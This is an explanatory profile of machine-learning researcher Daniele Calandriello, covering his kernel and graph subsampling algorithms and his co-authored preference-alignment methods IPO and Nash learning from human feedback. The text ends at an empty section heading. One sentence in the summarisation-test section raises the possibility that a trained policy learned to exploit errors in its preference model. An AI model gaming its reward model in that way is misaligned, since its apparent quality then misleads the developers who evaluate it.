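# Daniele Calandriello: from kernel methods at Inria Lille to preference alignment at Google DeepMind

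## Who is Daniele Calandriello, and what is on the public record?

Daniele Calandriello is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. Their early work made kernel methods, which are statistical techniques that compare data points, efficient enough to run on large datasets. Since 2023 they have co-written papers on training language models from human preferences, including those that introduced identity preference optimisation (IPO) and Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF). The bibliographic database csauthors lists at least 47 of their publications between 2013 and 2025.

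### Milan and Lille

Calandriello did their master's at Politecnico di Milano with Marcello Restelli's group, working on safety and efficiency in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Safe Policy Iteration*, a conference paper from this period, came out in 2013, and a longer journal version followed in 2021. "Safe" here means only that the method aims for steady improvement from one round of learning to the next, since approximation errors can make the program's new behaviour worse than the old. The Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence gave Calandriello its prize for the best thesis in the field, according to *2014 "Leonardo Lesmo" Award* (2014), a notice from the Politecnico's department of electronics, information and bioengineering (DEIB).

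Calandriello moved to Lille for a doctorate in SequeL, a team shared by Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and the university laboratory CRIStAL. Michal Valko and Alessandro Lazaric supervised the thesis, *Efficient Sequential Learning in Structured and Constrained Environments* (2017), which Calandriello defended on 18 December 2017. Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Michael Mahoney reviewed it, and Francis Bach and Mylène Maïda were its examiners. The thesis won a prize in artificial intelligence the following spring, which CRIStAL announced in *Daniele Calandriello wins thesis prize in artificial intelligence* (2018).

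Mahoney was a natural choice of reviewer. The thesis speeds up ridge leverage score sampling, a way of selecting the data points that are hardest to replace with the others. *Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Sketching* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2019) credits a 2015 paper by Alaoui and Mahoney with introducing the technique for kernel methods.

### Genoa, then DeepMind

The title page of the same paper, dated March 2019, shows Calandriello's next post. It lists Calandriello in Lorenzo Rosasco's group, the Laboratory for Computational and Statistical Learning, with addresses at the Istituto Italiano di Tecnologia (IIT) in Genoa and MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The *People* page of MaLGa, the University of Genoa's machine-learning centre, also lists Calandriello as a former postdoc, from 2018 to 2019. However, the paper gives a University of Genoa affiliation for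 Rosasco but not for Calandriello, so IIT was probably the formal host institution.

The end date of the postdoc is less clear than the MaLGa dates suggest. A follow-up from February 2020, *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification* (Calandriello, Carratino and colleagues, 2020), still gives an IIT e-mail address for Calandriello. Researchers often sign a paper with the affiliation under which they did the work, so this address does not rule out a departure in 2019. Calandriello had joined DeepMind by June 2020, when *Sampling from a k-DPP without looking at all items* (Calandriello, Dereziński and Valko, 2020) listed both Calandriello and Valko at DeepMind Paris. Valko, Calandriello's former supervisor, had joined in 2019, according to Valko's *resume michal valko*. In January 2021, Calandriello also began teaching a course on graphs in machine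 learning in the MVA master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay.

Calandriello probably did not join DeepMind to work on human preferences, since their first paper on the subject came more than three years after the move. Calandriello has described the job as research on scalable machine learning, and their interests from 2018 onwards as applying randomised subsampling to Bayesian optimisation, experimental design and reinforcement learning. Their publications from 2020 to 2022 fit that description, and include papers on sampling diverse subsets, kernel regression, what a continually learning system should keep in memory, and exploration in reinforcement learning. The first preference paper, *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, introduced IPO. It circulated in October 2023 and appeared at the AISTATS conference in 2024. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*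 also dates from 2023.

After that, the topics of his papers shifted quickly. Most of the titles that csauthors lists for 2024 concern the alignment of language models, which means trying to make their behaviour match what people want. One of the 2024 papers is still about an older interest, exploration driven by novelty.

### Co-authors and their employers

A fairly stable group wrote the preference papers. Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Daniel Guo, Bilal Piot, Rémi Munos, Mark Rowland, Valko and Calandriello wrote the IPO paper, according to ML Anthology's bibliography *Valko, Michal*. Yunhao Tang is another regular co-author, and Valko's *Publication Timeline* lists a paper he led with Guo, Munos, Valko, Calandriello and others.

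Calandriello also works with a second, mainly academic group. Calandriello and Valko wrote *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2024) with Daniil Tiapkin, Denis Belomestny, Éric Moulines and Alexey Naumov. The same six people and two others wrote *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which proposes a training method called Nash Prox. Tiapkin's affiliations on that paper are École Polytechnique and Université Paris-Saclay. One of the two additional co-authors, Kashif Rasul, works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and software.

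The recent Nash Prox paper lists Calandriello at Google DeepMind and Valko at Isara Labs. Valko left DeepMind in 2023, worked on Meta's Llama language models in 2024 and moved to a start-up in 2025. The two have therefore continued to publish together since Valko left DeepMind.

In that paper's short impact statement, the eight authors name better safety and robustness of interactive AI systems as possible benefits, and "mis-specifying human preferences or reinforcing annotator biases" as risks. In the introduction, they call aligning language models with human preferences and values "a central challenge for safe and beneficial AI". These passages are thin evidence of what Calandriello personally thinks about AI risk, because they are jointly written and some machine-learning conferences require an impact statement of every paper. Neither passage covers how governments should regulate AI.

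### The basic concepts

A kernel is a function that takes two data points and returns a number measuring how similar they are. For n points, the kernel matrix K is the table of all these similarities, with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. Kernel methods predict the value at a new point from its similarity to the points already known. In kernel ridge regression the prediction is

f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + γI)⁻¹ y

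Here y contains the n observed values, k(x) contains the similarities between the new point and the n known ones, and I is the identity matrix. The ridge level γ limits how closely the prediction fits noise in the data. The same formula gives the mean prediction of a Gaussian process, which the Genoa papers use to model uncertainty.

Such a model becomes more flexible as data accumulate, but the size of K is a problem. With 100,000 points, K has ten billion entries, which fill about 80 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The standard way of solving the equation exactly takes a number of steps proportional to n³, so ten times as much data needs a hundred times the memory and a thousand times the computation. Calandriello calls the resources needed to build the matrix the "curse of kernelization", and the thesis avoids it by replacing the full dataset with a small weighted subset, called a dictionary.

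The preference papers have a different central object, the policy, which they write as π. For a language model, π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and training changes these probabilities. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model from which training starts. Developers usually want the trained model to stay fairly close to it, because the reference already writes fluently and follows instructions. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

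KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. Each time a response comes up that the trained model gives twice as often as the reference does, it counts as log 2, about 0.69, in the average.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the common way of bringing human judgement into this training, and it has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, which yields the reference policy. Next they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which response each person prefers, and fit a reward model r(x, y), which assigns a score to every response. Finally they train the policy by reinforcement learning to make the following quantity as large as possible:

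average of r(x, y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The regularisation strength τ sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the reference policy. The model hardly changes if τ is very large, but it can drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates if τ is close to zero.

To get from comparisons to scores, the second step needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers y to y′ depends only on the difference between their scores:

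P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)))

People prefer a response with a one-point lead 73% of the time, and one with a two-point lead 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Scores of this kind force preferences into a single ranking, but a group's preferences do not always fit one. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than itself. Each annotator is consistent, and the cycle appears only when their preferences are combined. Tiapkin and colleagues give this possibility as one reason to do without a reward model, and they add that individuals often have cyclic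 preferences too.

A preference model takes both responses as input and returns the probability P(y ≻ y′ | x) directly. The only constraint is that the answer must not depend on the order of the pair, so P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x). The model can represent the cycle above, but a response no longer has a score of its own, because how good it is depends on which response it is compared with. "Train the policy to score well" is therefore an incomplete instruction, and IPO and NLHF are two ways of completing it.

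Whichever model they choose, developers need comparisons, which they can collect before or during training. Offline data are a fixed set of prompts, each with two responses, often written by another model, and a record of which response was preferred. Online data are generated during training. The current policy writes two responses, a judge picks one, and the training step adjusts the policy before it writes the next pair. Human judges are too slow for millions of such rounds, so a second model commonly takes their place. In their language-model experiments, Tiapkin and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters and used one with two billion as the judge. Offline data are cheaper and anyone can reuse them, but as the policy changes, its responses may become less similar to those in the dataset.

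## How did their early research make kernel and graph methods work on large datasets?

Calandriello's early algorithms choose the dictionary, the small subset of data that stands in for the full dataset, and come with proofs that using it changes the results little. Choosing a good subset is much harder than picking one at random, because it has to be done without first computing the full kernel matrix, a step the dictionary is meant to avoid.

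### Leverage scores and effective dimension

Drawing points uniformly, so that each has the same chance, works badly when a few points are unlike the rest, because a small sample will probably leave them out. Ridge leverage scores give such points a better chance. The score of point i is the i-th diagonal entry of a matrix built from K:

ℓᵢ = [K(K + γI)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

The score is close to 0 if other points can stand in for point i, and higher if none can. Adding up all the scores gives the effective dimension:

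d_eff(γ) = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ = sum over j of λⱼ / (λⱼ + γ)

The λⱼ are the eigenvalues of K, which measure how strong each separate pattern in the data is. A pattern much stronger than γ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one much weaker adds almost nothing.

In an example with 100 points, 99 are identical and the other has similarity 0 to them. Every point has similarity 1 to itself, and γ = 1. The duplicates form a single pattern with eigenvalue 99, which adds 99/100 to the effective dimension. This is split equally among them, so each has a leverage score of 0.01. The odd point has eigenvalue 1 and a leverage score of 0.5. The effective dimension of the 100 points is therefore only 1.49. Ten uniform draws with replacement miss the odd point about 90% of the time. When points are drawn with probability proportional to their leverage scores, the odd point has a 34% chance at each draw, and ten draws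 miss it about 2% of the time. Each selected point then gets a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection, so that one duplicate can represent the other 98.

Alaoui and Mahoney had shown in 2015 that leverage sampling needs a number of draws proportional to the effective dimension times a logarithmic factor. For uniform sampling, an earlier result by Francis Bach gives a number proportional to n times the largest score. In the example, n times the largest score is 50, while the effective dimension is 1.49.

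However, the formula for ℓᵢ contains all of K, so choosing which points to keep requires first computing the matrix that sampling was supposed to avoid. Alaoui and Mahoney also proposed a faster approximation, but the computation it requires grows sharply when the smallest eigenvalue of K is close to zero, as it often is.

### SQUEAK

In the thesis, Calandriello gets around this circularity by comparing each new point only with the current dictionary, and not with all the points that came before. The algorithm that does this is SQUEAK, short for "sequential approximation of kernel matrices", which Calandriello, Lazaric and Valko (2017), in *Distributed Adaptive Sampling for Kernel Matrix Approximation*, introduced. It reads the dataset once, one point at a time. For every point in the dictionary it stores a selection probability and a number of copies, at most q̄. With each new point it goes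 through three steps:

1. Expand: add the new point to the dictionary with probability 1 and q̄ copies.
2. Score: estimate the leverage score of every point now in the dictionary, from the similarities between dictionary points alone. The estimate is proportional to the part of a point that the weighted dictionary cannot reproduce.
3. Shrink: lower each point's probability to its estimated score, if that is smaller than the old probability. Each copy survives with a chance equal to the new probability divided by the old one. A point that loses its last copy leaves the dictionary for good.

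The example of the 99 duplicates shows why SQUEAK can safely drop points. The first duplicate to arrive has a score of 1/2. When the second arrives, both have 1/3, and after t duplicates each has 1/(t + 1). Their copies gradually disappear from the dictionary, while the odd point keeps a score of 1/2 no matter when it arrives. A new point can lower the scores of older points but never raise them, so SQUEAK never needs to recover a point it has dropped. A single new point also cannot reduce a score ℓ below ℓ/(1 + ℓ), the value reached when the new point is a duplicate, so the dictionary from one step earlier is still a good basis for the next round of scoring.

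Errors could still build up, since each dictionary helps to determine the next one. Most of the work in the proof goes into ruling this out. Let ε be the accuracy a user wants and δ the acceptable chance of failure. The theorem requires γ > 1 and sets

q̄ = 39α log(2n/δ) / ε², with α = (1 + ε)/(1 − ε)

With probability at least 1 − δ, every dictionary the algorithm builds is then accurate to within ε and contains at most 3q̄ · d_eff(γ) points. The running time is proportional to n · d_eff(γ)³, up to logarithmic factors. If the effective dimension stays fixed, doubling the data about doubles the running time, whereas computing the full matrix would take four times as long.

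The constants in this guarantee are large. For a million points, ε = 0.5 and δ = 1%, it allows about 27,000 dictionary points per unit of effective dimension. Once the effective dimension passes 37, the bound is larger than the dataset. The theorem is therefore more useful for predicting how the dictionary grows than for estimating memory use at that size. Real dictionaries may be far smaller, but the paper's main text has no experiments showing by how much.

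SQUEAK improved on the three authors' earlier algorithm, INK-ESTIMATE, whose dictionary size also depended on the largest eigenvalue of K. That eigenvalue could be as big as n, which would cancel the benefit. Cameron and Christopher Musco independently developed a method with time and memory guarantees comparable to SQUEAK's, but it makes several passes over the data, so it does not suit streaming data.

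The parallel version, DISQUEAK, splits the dataset between machines, and each machine builds its own dictionary. The algorithm then merges dictionaries in pairs by pooling their points, scoring them again and shrinking the result. A merge needs no information from the other machines, so many merges can run at once. With a million points and a balanced tree of merges, about 20 rounds are enough. The total amount of computation is only about twice that of the sequential version. Running each round fully in parallel would require a machine for every merge in the first round, or half a million machines. With a more realistic number of machines, k, the running time falls by a factor of about k.

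None of this helps much if the effective dimension is close to n. If all 100 points in the example had nothing in common, each would score 0.5, and leaving any out of the dictionary would lose information found in no other point. In the worst case, SQUEAK needs more memory than the full matrix by a factor of log n, as Calandriello, Lazaric and Valko (2026) note in *Pack only the essentials*. They posted this short account of SQUEAK in 2026 but evidently wrote it before the 2017 paper, since it treats the parallel version as future work.

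The same short account suggests starting again with a larger γ when a dictionary outgrows the available memory. This lowers the effective dimension but reduces accuracy. In kernel ridge regression, the error on the dataset is at most (1 + ρ/(1 − ε))² times that of the exact method, where ρ is the dictionary's ridge level divided by the regression's. At ε = 0.5, this bound is 1.44 times the exact method's error when ρ = 0.1, and nine times when the ridge levels are equal. The method therefore saves most on datasets with a lot of repetition, or where the noise already justifies a high ridge level.

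### Thinning out graphs

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them, and on large graphs the edges are usually what fills the memory. Facebook's network had about 1.39 billion users and a trillion connections when Calandriello, Lazaric and colleagues (2016), in *Incremental Spectral Sparsification for Large-Scale Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, used it as an illustration. In semi-supervised learning on a graph, only a few nodes have labels, and the task is to predict the rest on the assumption that connected nodes tend to have the same label. A common method, the harmonic function solution, looks for values such that each unlabelled node has the weighted average of its neighbours' values. The computation relies on the graph's Laplacian, a matrix L with the property that

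fᵀLf = sum over edges of (edge weight) × (difference between the values at its two ends)²

This sum measures how much the predicted values f differ between nodes joined by an edge. The aim of thinning is to remove most edges while keeping the sum nearly the same for every possible f.

The selection scores each edge by its effective resistance, a term from electrical circuits. If every edge is a resistor, an edge that provides the only connection between two parts of the graph has a high effective resistance, and an edge with many detours around it has a low one. For example, a graph might have two groups of 100 nodes, with every node connected to every other in its group and a single bridge joining the groups. If all edges have weight 1, the bridge has an effective resistance of 1 and each of the 9,900 other edges has 0.02. A thousand uniform draws miss the bridge about 90% of the time, in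 which case no label can pass between the groups. A thousand draws in proportion to effective resistance miss it 0.6% of the time.

The 2016 algorithm, Sparse-HFS, predates SQUEAK and uses a thinning routine from Kelner and Levin. It loads the edges in blocks, adds each block to the thinned graph built so far, estimates the resistances again and resamples. SQUEAK's shrink step has the same form. Sparse-HFS needs memory proportional to n log² n, however many edges the original graph has, and keeps the sum above within a factor of 1 ± ε of its original value.

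Calandriello and colleagues tested Sparse-HFS on 12,100 artificial points with only four labels. At the setting where the full graph gave the best accuracy, the thinned graph was almost as accurate with under 10% of the edges. They then classified 75,419 emails as spam or not, with 20, 100 or 1,000 labels. Sparse-HFS did best when each email was linked to its 3,000 nearest neighbours, and the thinned graph kept 5% of those links. Its accuracy was competitive with that of other large-scale methods. The spam test is weaker evidence because the exact method needed too much memory to run, so they could not measure how much accuracy was lost by thinning. They also compared running times using theoretical formulas rather than measurements, and they call the experiment preliminary.

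The ridge level entered the graph work two years later. Calandriello, Koutis and colleagues (2018), in *Improved Large-Scale Graph Learning through Ridge Spectral Sparsification*, replaced effective resistance with

r_e(γ) = b_eᵀ(L + γI)⁻¹b_e

where the vector b_e encodes the two ends of edge e and its weight. This is the ridge leverage score with edges in place of data points, and the sum over all edges is again an effective dimension. At γ = 0 that sum is n − 1 for every connected graph. A higher γ lowers it and allows a smaller thinned graph, sometimes a much smaller one if most eigenvalues of L are tiny. Their algorithm, DiSRe, also merges partial results from several machines, and needs only about log n rounds of communication.

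In the two-group graph, setting γ = 1 lowers the bridge's score from 1 to about 0.04, while the other edges stay at about 0.02. A thousand draws then miss the bridge 82% of the time. This does little harm if the learning method adds a similar ridge term to L, because the method would largely ignore such a weak connection anyway. A method that depends on the bridge to spread labels needs a much smaller γ. The paper therefore recommends the ridge version for tasks that regularise L in this way.

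### From fixed datasets to sequential decisions

After the doctorate, Calandriello turned to problems where the algorithm's own choices determine which data it gets. Suppose a laboratory can choose between A recipes, and each trial gives a noisy measurement of how good a recipe is. Over T trials, the regret is the total shortfall compared with using the best recipe every time:

R_T = sum over t of [f(best recipe) − f(recipe chosen at step t)]

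A "no-regret" algorithm is one whose average regret per trial, R_T/T, goes to zero as T grows.

GP-UCB, a standard algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues introduced in 2010, fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. For each option x this gives a predicted mean μₜ(x) and a standard deviation σₜ(x). The algorithm then tries the option with the highest optimistic score,

μₜ(x) + cₜσₜ(x)

where a larger cₜ favours options about which little is known. After t trials, each standard deviation takes about t² operations, so choosing between A options takes about A·t². The ten-thousandth choice costs a hundred times as much as the thousandth.

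Calandriello and colleagues proposed BKB (budgeted kernel bandit) in 2019 to reduce this computation. It computes approximate means and standard deviations from a dictionary of options already tried. Leverage scores fit the problem well because, when γ equals the variance of the noise, a trial's leverage score is the remaining variance at that option divided by γ. If the points in the earlier example were trials, the option tried 99 times would have a variance of 0.01, and the one tried once would have 0.5. Choosing dictionary points by their variance was already a common rule of thumb, and the team used this equivalence to prove that it works.

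At each step, BKB picks the option with the highest approximate score, observes the result and builds a new dictionary. Unlike SQUEAK, it reconsiders all past trials each time, including each one with a probability proportional to its estimated variance. SQUEAK's proof does not cover BKB because it assumes that the incoming data do not depend on the dictionary, whereas BKB's dictionary influences which option it picks next. The BKB paper leaves open whether a version that forgets dropped points would keep the same guarantees.

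Many earlier approximations underestimated the uncertainty of options far from the dictionary, a problem called "variance starvation", and so could neglect options worth exploring. BKB starts from an option's exact prior variance and subtracts only what the dictionary can account for, so an option unlike anything in the dictionary keeps nearly all of its uncertainty. With ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that every estimated variance is within a factor of three of the exact one.

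The dictionary's size scales with the effective dimension of the options tried so far, which reduces the number of operations per step from about A·t² to about A·d_eff², ignoring logarithmic factors. At step 10,000 with an effective dimension of 100, that is 10,000 operations per option instead of 100 million. Constant factors offset part of this reduction, and setting ε = 0.5 alone multiplies the number of operations per step by 12.

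BKB's regret is at most of the order of √T · d_eff · log T, so it is a no-regret algorithm as long as the effective dimension grows slowly enough. This bound is within a factor of about 3 log T of GP-UCB's at ε = 0.5. For 10,000 trials that factor is about 28, a large gap, though the actual regret of the two algorithms may be much closer. The paper's main text supports BKB almost entirely with mathematics. Its one simulation shows that the uncertainty estimates behave well on a one-dimensional function, but does not compare BKB's running time with GP-UCB's.

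A fixed level of accuracy is enough for BKB because its mistakes change its dictionary, which keeps small errors from adding up over thousands of trials. If BKB overestimates a poor option, it selects that option repeatedly, and the option eventually enters the dictionary, improving the estimates around it. Methods that fix the size of their approximation in advance cannot adjust in this way, and their regret may grow in proportion to T.

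BKB still has to compute a score for every option at every step, which is impossible when the options form a continuous range, such as all temperatures between two limits. The 2020 follow-up by Calandriello's group, *Near-linear Time Gaussian Process Optimization with Adaptive Batching and Resparsification*, also used a fixed set of options. *Ada-BKB* (2021) extended the approach to continuous ranges by refining a grid during the search, with the same regret bound as BKB.

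### Exploration at DeepMind

At DeepMind, Calandriello continued to work on what an algorithm should try next, now in reinforcement learning. *BYOL-Explore* (2022) gives a program an extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly, so that it seeks out what it has not yet learned. Calandriello's co-authors on it include all those from the IPO paper except Rowland. *Model-free Posterior Sampling via Learning Rate Randomization* (2023) makes a program explore by randomising how much each new observation changes its estimates. Its authors include everyone who wrote *Demonstration-Regularized RL*. Both groups with which Calandriello published on preferences had therefore already worked together on exploration.

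## How can a language model learn from preferences that no single score captures?

### DPO and IPO

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It relies on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), leaving out the prompt x for brevity. Read in reverse, this means that every policy implies a set of rewards. For a pair in which people preferred response y_w to response y_l, let

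h = log [π(y_w) / π(y_l)] − log [π_ref(y_w) / π_ref(y_l)]

This is how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred response, on a log scale, and the implied reward gap is τh. Putting that gap into the Bradley-Terry model gives the loss that DPO minimises:

DPO loss = average over pairs of −log σ(τh), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty for leaving the reference policy can stop working under this loss. In the Bradley-Terry model, a response that wins 80% of the time leads by 1.4 points, one that wins 99% of the time leads by 4.6, and one that always wins has an infinite lead. Since τh has to match the lead, h is then infinite however large τ is, and the trained policy never gives the losing response.

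Unanimous results are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer one response, it wins all three of three comparisons about half the time, and with a single comparison per pair every result is unanimous. In theory RLHF has the same weakness, because its optimal policy is the same as DPO's whenever the best-fitting rewards are finite. Azar and colleagues attribute RLHF's greater robustness to its reward model, which in practice underfits unanimous preferences and so keeps the gap between the two responses' rewards finite. DPO has no reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

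Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises

average probability that a response from π beats one from μ − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where μ is the policy that wrote the responses in the dataset. "Identity" refers to the function that the objective applies to each preference probability p. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds, log [p/(1 − p)]. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% counts more than five times as much as going from 50% to 60%. IPO uses p itself, which cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always carries some weight.

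For the policy that maximises this objective, h equals the difference between the two responses' average win rates against μ, divided by τ. A dataset does not contain those win rates, only the result of each comparison. Azar and colleagues prove that the results are enough. Each comparison enters the loss twice, with a target of 1/τ for h when the winner comes first and a target of 0 when the loser does. Apart from a constant, the two squared errors average to

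IPO loss = average over pairs of (h − 1/(2τ))²

DPO's loss on a pair keeps falling as h grows, whereas IPO's starts to rise once h passes 1/(2τ).

Suppose there are only two possible responses, y1 and y2, and y1 always beats y2. Suppose also that the reference policy gives them equal probability and that they appear equally often in the data. DPO moves the probability of y1 to 1 at any τ, whereas IPO moves it to σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.993 for τ = 0.1, 0.622 for τ = 1 and 0.512 for τ = 10.

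Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on problems with three or four responses and no language model. When the data ranked three responses consistently, DPO converged on the top one at every τ they tried. It also gave zero probability to any response that never won a comparison. They consider this second failure much more common in real data, where many responses appear only once or twice. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

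*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes a drawback of the fixed target. At τ = 0.1, the target multiplies the reference policy's odds in favour of the preferred response by e⁵, or about 148. If the reference policy gives the worse response a thousand times as often as the better one, a policy with zero loss still gives the worse one more often. This is partly the normal effect of a penalty for leaving the reference policy, but it means that a low IPO loss does not guarantee the right ranking. The proof that the loss has a single best policy also assumes that the data cover every response the reference policy can produce, which no text dataset comes close to doing.

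### Where a single score fails

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, but it still reduces each response to one number, its average win rate against μ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that without regularisation, IPO, DPO and RLHF are equivalent because all three favour the response with the highest average win rate.

This makes one example in the IPO paper puzzling. In it, y1 beats y2 99% of the time but loses to y3 and y4 75% of the time, while y4 beats each other response 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picks y4 and DPO picks y1. If all pairs are equally common, however, y4 averages a 69% win rate and y1 50%, so an exact DPO solution would also favour y4. The reported difference probably came from the sampled data or the training run. The evidence that IPO keeps the penalty effective is much stronger than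 the evidence that it chooses a better response.

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure how badly scores fit a set of preferences. For three responses, they add up the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each log-odds is the difference between two responses' scores, so the sum is zero. If the preferences form a cycle in which each response beats the next one with probability 2/3, the sum is 3 log 2, or about 2.1. The "triangle-curl" is the average square of this sum over random triples, and it is zero only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

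Preferences can fail this test without forming a cycle. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 69% of the time. If people prefer A to C only 55% of the time, no scores fit, even though the ranking A, B, C is consistent. Wills and colleagues prove that a larger model cannot remove the part of DPO's error caused by this mismatch.

### The preference game

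*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaced IPO's fixed opponent μ with one that can be any policy. The paper first circulated in December 2023 and appeared at the ICML conference in 2024. Calandriello is one of nine authors listed as equal contributors.

NLHF first trains a preference model and then sets up a game between two policies. One player chooses π and the other π′, and each receives the probability that its response wins:

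P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′

The goal is the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible. Because the game is symmetric, that worst result is exactly one half, so no other policy beats this one more than half the time. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The version used for training adds the familiar penalty on both sides:

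P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium.

Their main example has three responses and three groups of people. The first group always prefers y2 to y1, the second y1 to y3, and the third y3 to y2. Each group is indifferent between the responses in the other two pairs. The first group makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two 1/3 + ε/2 each, so at ε = 0.1 the shares are 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%. Across the whole population, y2 beats y1 61.7% of the time, y1 beats y3 69.2%, and y3 beats y2 69.2%.

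If the data contain all three equally often, y1 has the highest average win rate, at 52.5%. A reward model therefore scores it highest, and RLHF without a penalty always picks y1, although a policy that always answers y2 would beat it 61.7% of the time. The unregularised equilibrium gives y1 and y2 with probability 0.383 each and y3 with probability 0.233. Any response wins exactly half the time against this mixture, so the equilibrium only ties with the policy that always answers y1, but unlike that policy, it has no rival that beats it more than half the time.

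The equilibrium is also more stable. If ε moves from slightly above zero to slightly below, the reward model's highest-scoring response changes from y1 to y2, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. The reward model's ranking also depends on how often people compared each response. If y3 makes up a fifth of the responses in the data instead of a third, and the other two split the rest equally, y2 scores highest even though people's preferences are the same. A perfect preference model would give the same answers in both cases because it estimates each pair separately, though a real one will still be less accurate on pairs that are rare in its training data.

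### Nash-MD

An obvious way to look for the equilibrium is self-play, in which the policy repeatedly learns to beat its current self. In games with cycles, however, the policy can keep circling the equilibrium, much as a rock-paper-scissors player does who always counters the last move. In many methods the average of all past policies does converge, but computing with that average means storing many copies of a language model. Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent, a standard optimisation method) so that the latest policy converges by itself. With a step size η, each update has three steps:

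1. Mix: build an opponent π_mix, proportional to π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β, with the mixture weight β set to ητ.
2. Compare: for each response y, find P(y ≻ π_mix), the probability that it beats a response from the opponent.
3. Reweight: make the new policy proportional to π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix)).

The opponent is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the two policies' probabilities. The KL penalty is also built from these logarithms, so starting the update from the mixture applies the penalty without a separate term. Ordinary mirror descent starts from the same mixture but compares responses with the current policy, while Nash-MD also uses the mixture for the comparison. Because of this change, the leftover penalty terms in the convergence proof combine into the equilibrium's payoff against the mixture. This payoff is never below one half, so those terms cannot push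 the policy further from the equilibrium.

If the step size at step t is 2/(τ(t + 2)), the policy after T steps satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

where π* is the regularised equilibrium. At τ = 0.1 the bound falls to 0.1 after about 8,000 steps. At τ = 0.008, the value in the paper's experiments, it is still 12.5 after 10,000 steps, which is too loose to be informative. The theorem also assumes a policy that stores a separate probability for every response, and exact knowledge of the win probabilities.

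The language-model version, Nash-MD-PG, is an approximation. The current policy generates one response and the mixture generates another. The preference model then estimates the probability that the first is preferred. If that probability, after the penalty, is above one half, a gradient step makes the first response more likely. Here developers can choose β independently of τ. The method becomes self-play when β is 0, and the second response always comes from the reference policy when β is 1.

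### The summarisation test

Munos and colleagues tried the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and a preference model, each with three billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. At their best, the reward model matched human choices on about 76% of the test pairs and the preference model on about 78%. They trained each policy for 10,000 steps, then used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google model, to judge 2,000 pairs of summaries for every two policies compared. The margin of error is at most 2.3 percentage points.

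| Mixture weight β | Win rate against the RLHF baseline |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (reference policy as opponent) | 14.8% |

The model with β = 0.125 did best and beat self-play 59.2% of the time. But the model with β = 0.25 roughly tied with self-play, winning 50.4% of the time, so the evidence for mixing comes from only a few settings. Training against the reference policy alone did badly, perhaps because the policy overfitted to the preference model's comparisons with one weak opponent.

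No human rated the final summaries, and the result depended heavily on which model judged them. Self-play scored 74.1% against the RLHF baseline under the preference model used in training, with the KL penalties counted, but 48.9% under PaLM 2. The penalties may explain part of the gap, but a gap would also appear if the policy had learned to exploit errors in the preference model.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" says the goal was "not to show the superiority of a method over another one". It notes that RLHF and NLHF relied on different learned models, whose quality also affects the result, and that the methods were not carefully tuned. The experiment shows that Nash-MD can train a language model, but it leaves open whether NLHF is better than RLHF.

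### Cycles, mixed answers and cost

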